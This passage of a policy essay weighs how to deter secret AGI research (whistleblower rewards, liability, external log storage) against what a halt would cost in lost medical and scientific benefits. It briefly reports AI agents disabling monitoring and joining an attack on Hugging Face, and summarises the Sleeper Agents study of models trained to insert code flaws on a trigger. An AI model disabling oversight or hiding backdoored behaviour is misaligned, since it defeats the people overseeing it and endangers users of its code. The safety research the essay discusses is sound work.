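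Early raids depend on early information, which employees are most likely to have. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2023 it paid one person nearly $279 million. Even the minimum 10% share of a $1.2 billion fine on Halden would be $120 million, more than 30 times what the engineer in the earlier example gained from the illegal job.

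Rewards seem to bring in more reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government often pays informers a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards probably do not explain the whole gap.

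A reward set as a percentage of the fine could also tempt an employee to wait for the crime to grow before reporting it. That delay could be disastrous in an AGI project, so a statute should pay most for the earliest report. It would need to offer a fixed sum for cases that ended in prison terms without a fine.

Immunity can work alongside rewards. American competition authorities don't prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated that the current version of this policy raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation of new cartels by 59%. These figures depend heavily on his model, because nobody can observe undiscovered cartels. The same suspicion could undermine a secret AI project, particularly if several companies shared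 the work.

Auditors inside AI companies could raise p close to 100% for a known developer if they told the truth. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a way to make auditors more truthful, using pollution audits of 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

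An AI law could copy all of those rules cheaply because there are so few frontier developers. But auditors wouldn't help against a project the government didn't suspect existed, so they could supplement rewards for informers but not replace them.

### Liability for executives and for harm

A company can reimburse an executive's fine or insure against it, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the term personally. Personal liability therefore punishes the people who decide whether to break the law, even if the company is bankrupt by the time of the trial. A court could also reclaim bonuses and the proceeds of share sales, which would recover some of the money taken out before a fine is imposed.

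Executives may respond by making sure they never learn anything incriminating. American food law can hold executives liable anyway. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over food that rats had contaminated in a company warehouse. Park had told subordinates to fix the problem, but he was liable because he had the authority to prevent it and had not done so. His fine was only $250, and courts would probably want clearer proof of fault before sending an AI executive to prison on this basis.

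Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers would have to pay for any harm such a system caused, however careful they had been, while developers of more limited AI would get safe harbours. The proposal would push companies towards safer products without requiring an official to judge each one. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees liability for severe harms as the way to give developers' other duties consequences, but warns that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

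American judges apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but that courts are reluctant to extend the list. Legislation would resolve the question much sooner, since lawsuits can take years and most end in a settlement that creates no precedent.

Strict liability also raises p, because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness. But the victim must still show that a particular model caused the harm, and may never learn that AI was involved. A company also still can't pay more than it owns. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to the nuclear industry, which relies on insurance, shared compensation funds and government help for damage that no one company could pay for. A shared fund would help victims, but it would weaken deterrence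 unless riskier developers had to pay more into it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes before they happen, through extra damages after a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Suppose accidents like the Hugging Face break-in are a thousand times as likely as a related catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The developer should then pay an additional $1 billion for each accident. A jury would find such odds very hard to estimate, but even a rough figure would make companies take small accidents more seriously.

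All these forms of liability apply only after an injury, so they can make developers more careful about releasing AI but can do little to enforce a ban on research. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to choose one, and the case for regulation is even stronger for AGI.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents could make secret projects harder to detect by reducing the number of people who know about them. Suppose each person in a forbidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If agents take over most of the work and the team shrinks to 10, the chance falls to about 10%. If the project would bring a gain of $10 billion and every report leads to punishment, the fine needed to deter it rises from about $16 billion to $105 billion.

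The government cannot make up the difference by threatening the AI agents, because they have no money to lose and prison would not deter a program that its owner can copy. It could threaten the remaining people with harsher penalties, but they would be the founders and true believers whom penalties deter least.

Agents need chips, so officials could look for chips instead of people. But the smuggling cases show that large numbers of chips can disappear for months, so governments should not count on this method until they have a reliable register of where the chips are.

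Agents can also leave much better evidence than people. METR could work out how many of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, whereas investigators can rarely reconstruct an unrecorded conversation between two engineers. But a company planning a crime could delete the records or never keep them, and OpenAI has found that agents themselves can sometimes disable monitoring. The law should therefore require developers to store their agents' logs with someone outside the company, and should punish a missing log almost as severely as the research it might have revealed.

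## What deterrence would cost in lost benefits

If governments stopped AGI research, people would lose whatever cures and discoveries it would have produced. Harsh penalties would also scare some scientists away from lawful work, and the monitoring needed to catch offenders would reduce scientists' privacy.

Nobody knows how much good AGI would have done. A 20-year halt might be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the chance of human extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, or it might need to cut that chance by 15 points, depending mainly on how many deaths AI would have prevented. The loss of lawful research is easier to limit, because legislators can reserve prison for people who defy an order to stop.

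### When a halt would break even

Suppose a halt lasts T years, and more advanced AI would have saved L lives in each of those years. If extinction would kill N people, the halt saves as many lives as it loses, in expectation, when it cuts the chance of extinction by (L × T)/N.

If AI would have saved 1 million people a year, slightly fewer than tuberculosis kills, a 20-year halt would lead to 20 million more deaths. In a population of 8 billion, the halt would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused. But the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented 60 million of those deaths each year, the halt would lead to 1.2 billion more deaths and would have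 to cut the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points.

| Assumption | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have saved 1 million people a year | 20 million | 0.25 points |
| AI would have saved 60 million a year | 1.2 billion | 15 points |
| There was a one-in-ten chance that AI would have saved 60 million a year | 120 million on average | 1.5 points |
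| 60 million a year, also counting 100 billion future people | 1.2 billion | 1.1 points |
| 60 million a year, and the halt never ends | All 8 billion, eventually | 100 points |

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But if the risk is 10%, a halt can remove only that much. Even a perfectly effective 20-year halt would then leave people alive now worse off on balance if AI would have ended nearly all deaths, though much better off if AI would have saved only 1 million people a year.

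Counting people who are not yet born makes a temporary halt look much better, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would lose only the people who die before cures arrive. The number of these deaths doesn't depend on whether the cures would have arrived in 5 years or in 15, since the halt delays them by 20 years either way. Under a permanent halt, everyone now alive would eventually die of something that AI could have cured, and no reduction in risk would make up for that if only living people counted.

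### Economic models of the gamble

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) imagines a technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long society should keep using it. He admits he made up the risk figure.

By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. In Jones's model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk. Beyond that point, the expected loss of life outweighs the extra income.

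How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their welfare, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit falls faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, they should never switch it on.

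Medical progress matters far more than wealth in this kind of model. Under the more cautious assumption about money, Jones finds that 10% growth justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%, but halving the death rate while keeping growth at 10% would raise it to 29%. This is because longer lives directly offset the risk of death, while extra wealth adds little for people who are already rich.

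Jones also tries giving much more weight to the distant future. With infinite wealth but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1%. With a halved death rate, it rises above 90%. This second result points the opposite way from the break-even figures, where counting future people favours the halt, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Never using it would deny longer lives to every later generation, which a 20-year halt would not do.

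This model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes safer while people wait. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to consider pausing as well. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Bostrom's paper is mainly about delaying superintelligence, but he also compares launching it at once with never launching it. He considers only people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because rejuvenation would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the chance would have to be below 33%.

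Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if they launch today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. The formula gives these delays.

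| Chance of catastrophe today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A 20-year wait is best only if today's risk is about 80% or higher. If safety research is slow, people die waiting while the danger hardly changes, and fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system.

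Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, before anyone has a dangerous model to control. Bostrom's late pause would probably produce better safety research, but a company would have to hold a working AGI for months without misusing it or letting anyone steal it. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so the company would be tempted throughout the pause to hurry before competitors caught up.

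The 97% figure also depends on ignoring future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this was correct. He had planned a second analysis on preventing extinction, but warned in the preface to the online version that he might never do it. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position "abhorrent".

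Bostrom and Jones note that the gamble suits some people better than others. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from it, and the old and ill have less time to wait. The officials who would negotiate a halt are mostly healthy and well off, so they may underestimate how much other people would lose from one.

Even someone who accepts these models has a reason to want a law. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger ones. A founder who wants to live for centuries may therefore take a risk that is too high for everyone else.

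### Whether narrow AI could supply the benefits

People would lose little from a halt if they could have most of the cures without AGI, as Aguirre argues they could. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks such tools could transform medicine and speed up science while people stayed in control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise encourages research on specific applications.

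Two narrow AI systems in medicine offer good evidence for this view. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, radiologists using AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

But general models have also proved useful in medicine. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models, that could advise on almost any complaint a patient brought to a clinic. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though their patients did not report clearly better recoveries.

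General models have a bigger advantage in open-ended science. In 2025 Google's "AI co-scientist", built on its Gemini model, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same answer, which it had not yet published. In mathematics, another Gemini system found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than in the method mathematicians had used since 1969. General models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

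So an exemption for narrow AI would probably preserve much of the benefit in medicine but far less in mathematics and basic science. The loss would be smaller under an agreement that let people keep using existing general models, as Scher and colleagues propose. The Nairobi clinics could keep using their assistant, for example, and thousands of clinics that have never tried one could start.

The exemption would also be hard to write. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit, so its developers would have needed special permission. Narrow tools can be dangerous too. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed the safety setting on a drug-design model, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

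Even a very narrow model like that might be illegal under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because helping to design weapons of mass destruction is one of the bill's precursor traits. Congress would need to exempt medical tools explicitly and attach security conditions to the dangerous ones.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the permanent ban too broad and prefers Aguirre's proposed rule. Under that rule, developers could still build narrow tools and systems they reasonably expect to be well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build stronger general systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they can control them. This rule is better than exempting a list of good causes, because a company could describe almost any project as medical research. The authority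 would still need to measure abilities reliably.

### Lawful research abandoned out of fear

People sometimes give up lawful and useful work for fear that a court will punish them by mistake, which economists call over-deterrence. Suppose a university researcher wants to run a safety experiment that is worth $20,000 to her career, and thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a court will wrongly convict her. If she values her freedom as much as the engineer tempted by a secret AGI project did, a 20-year sentence is like losing $8.5 million. Her expected loss is $42,500, so she drops the experiment.

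That engineer would gain $3.6 million and has a 25% chance of the same sentence. The expected loss is about $2.1 million, so the engineer takes the job. The law has stopped the safety experiment but not the secret project. A longer sentence would frighten the researcher more and do little to deter the engineer. Better detection of real offenders would deter the engineer, and fewer mistakes would reassure the researcher.

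Safety researchers are easy to deter because they receive so little of the benefit they produce. An experiment that prevents a disaster benefits everyone, but the researcher who ran it may get only a publication. If she were taken to court, she could lose her job and spend years paying lawyers, even if she won.

Safety research is also particularly likely to look illegal, because researchers often have to create the behaviour they want to prevent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. The finding that standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour was an important warning. The American bill makes deceiving humans a forbidden trait. *Reason* objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done,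 and Hubinger's models illustrate the problem.

Some safety methods also make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes. It later helped turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. A scientist who invented a better version could not be sure whether prosecutors would treat it as a safety technique or as a forbidden improvement in training.

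### What earlier controls did to research

The China Initiative shows how far fear can spread beyond the people prosecutors charge. The US Department of Justice ran this campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, and charged several university scientists with hiding ties to China. Some cases collapsed, including that of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee who lost his job before a judge acquitted him.

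Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research, and that 45% of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. These figures could be too high, because frightened people may have been more willing to answer the survey. Even so, prosecutors had charged only a tiny fraction of the people who were afraid.

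Research can recover from controls milder than a criminal ban. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* that American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below its expected level over the next two years. It then rebounded, mainly because of elite universities and scientists with foreign partners. Nobody risked prison for this research, so a criminal ban on AI work might have a more lasting effect.

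Extra funding can make up for some of the lost research. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress introduced background checks, set criminal penalties for mishandling dangerous germs, and greatly increased funding. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) found that research on anthrax and Ebola grew, but that each paper cost two to five times as much as before. A government that banned AGI research should therefore expect to pay much more for the same amount of safety research.

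### Privacy and false suspicion

Monitoring researchers would cast suspicion on many innocent people, because so few researchers would be doing forbidden work. Suppose officials interview 70,000 AI researchers, of whom 20 are doing forbidden work, and judge each person correctly 95% of the time. They would flag 19 of the offenders, along with about 3,500 people who had done nothing wrong. Those people would have good reason to avoid any experiment close to what is forbidden.

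People also change their behaviour merely because they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which were legal to read, fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

Officials could intrude less on people's privacy by monitoring chips first and questioning people only when they had specific evidence, since monitoring a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life. But monitoring chips would not detect small-scale work on algorithms, and governments worried about that work would be tempted to extend their surveillance of people. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction.

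### Protecting lawful work

Legislators could remove much of the fear by reserving prison for researchers who defy officials. Officials who thought an experiment crossed the line would first order the researcher to stop, and she would commit a crime only if she carried on or hid the work. A researcher who made an honest mistake would then lose her experiment instead of spending 20 years in prison. Starting a large training run over a published limit would be a crime even without a prior order, because nobody does so by accident and the run might do its damage before an order arrived.

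Clear rules would also help. A limit on compute is much easier to follow than a ban on research that "materially" advances towards superintelligence. A list of forbidden methods would go out of date quickly, though, and secret projects would learn from a detailed one which methods work best. The regulator could publish the compute limits and a list of clearly permitted research, and answer questions about the rest in private.

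The draft treaty would let researchers ask for such answers, but these would do little to protect researchers if prosecutors could ignore them. The American tax authority issues private rulings that it normally has to honour, provided the taxpayer disclosed all the relevant facts. An AI regulator could do the same and have perhaps 30 days to answer. Small projects could go ahead if it didn't answer in time.

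A safe harbour protects people from prosecution or lawsuits if they meet set conditions. Computer security researchers had to fight for this protection. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music copy protection after the recording industry threatened legal action. American regulators created a copyright-law exemption for good-faith security research in 2015, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge such researchers under the main hacking law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes similar protection for AI research, because companies' terms of service can deter outsiders from testing their models.

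An AGI ban could include a safe harbour for registered safety projects that use small or existing models on isolated computers and report dangerous results to the regulator. Companies would try to pass off ordinary development as safety research, and sometimes the two are the same. The compute limit would therefore have to apply to these projects too, and inspectors would need access to the experiments.

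### Research that moves abroad

Strict rules in one country can send research to another. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, left California for Cambridge in 2001, when American funding was in doubt. Marcus thinks a ban in the United States alone would guarantee that the country fell behind.

This is a strong objection to a national ban and the best argument for a duty on all states. If only the United States stopped, Americans could still buy medicines discovered with the help of foreign AI, so they would lose fewer benefits than the break-even figures imply. But they would gain little safety, because a superintelligence built abroad could kill them too. A duty on all states would make the halt far more effective, but everyone would then bear the full loss of benefits.

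A worldwide ban would be harder to correct if it turned out to be a mistake. Bostrom points out that if every country strictly enforced the ban, nobody could carry on the work, so a temporary halt might become permanent. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt once certain conditions were met, such as years of proven success in AI safety research and wide agreement that the methods work. They add that governments might also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. The halt might never end if governments insisted on all of these conditions.

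An expiry date would force governments to reconsider, but it might not change much. The American budget clause that blocks mitochondrial donation expires every year, and Congress has renewed it each time since 2015. A treaty could require a new scientific review before each renewal, including an estimate of the lives lost to the delay.

If the halt expired, companies might have years of stockpiled chips and unused ideas. Bostrom warns that this could cause a sudden leap in AI, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. Governments should therefore raise the limits gradually and test new models at each step.
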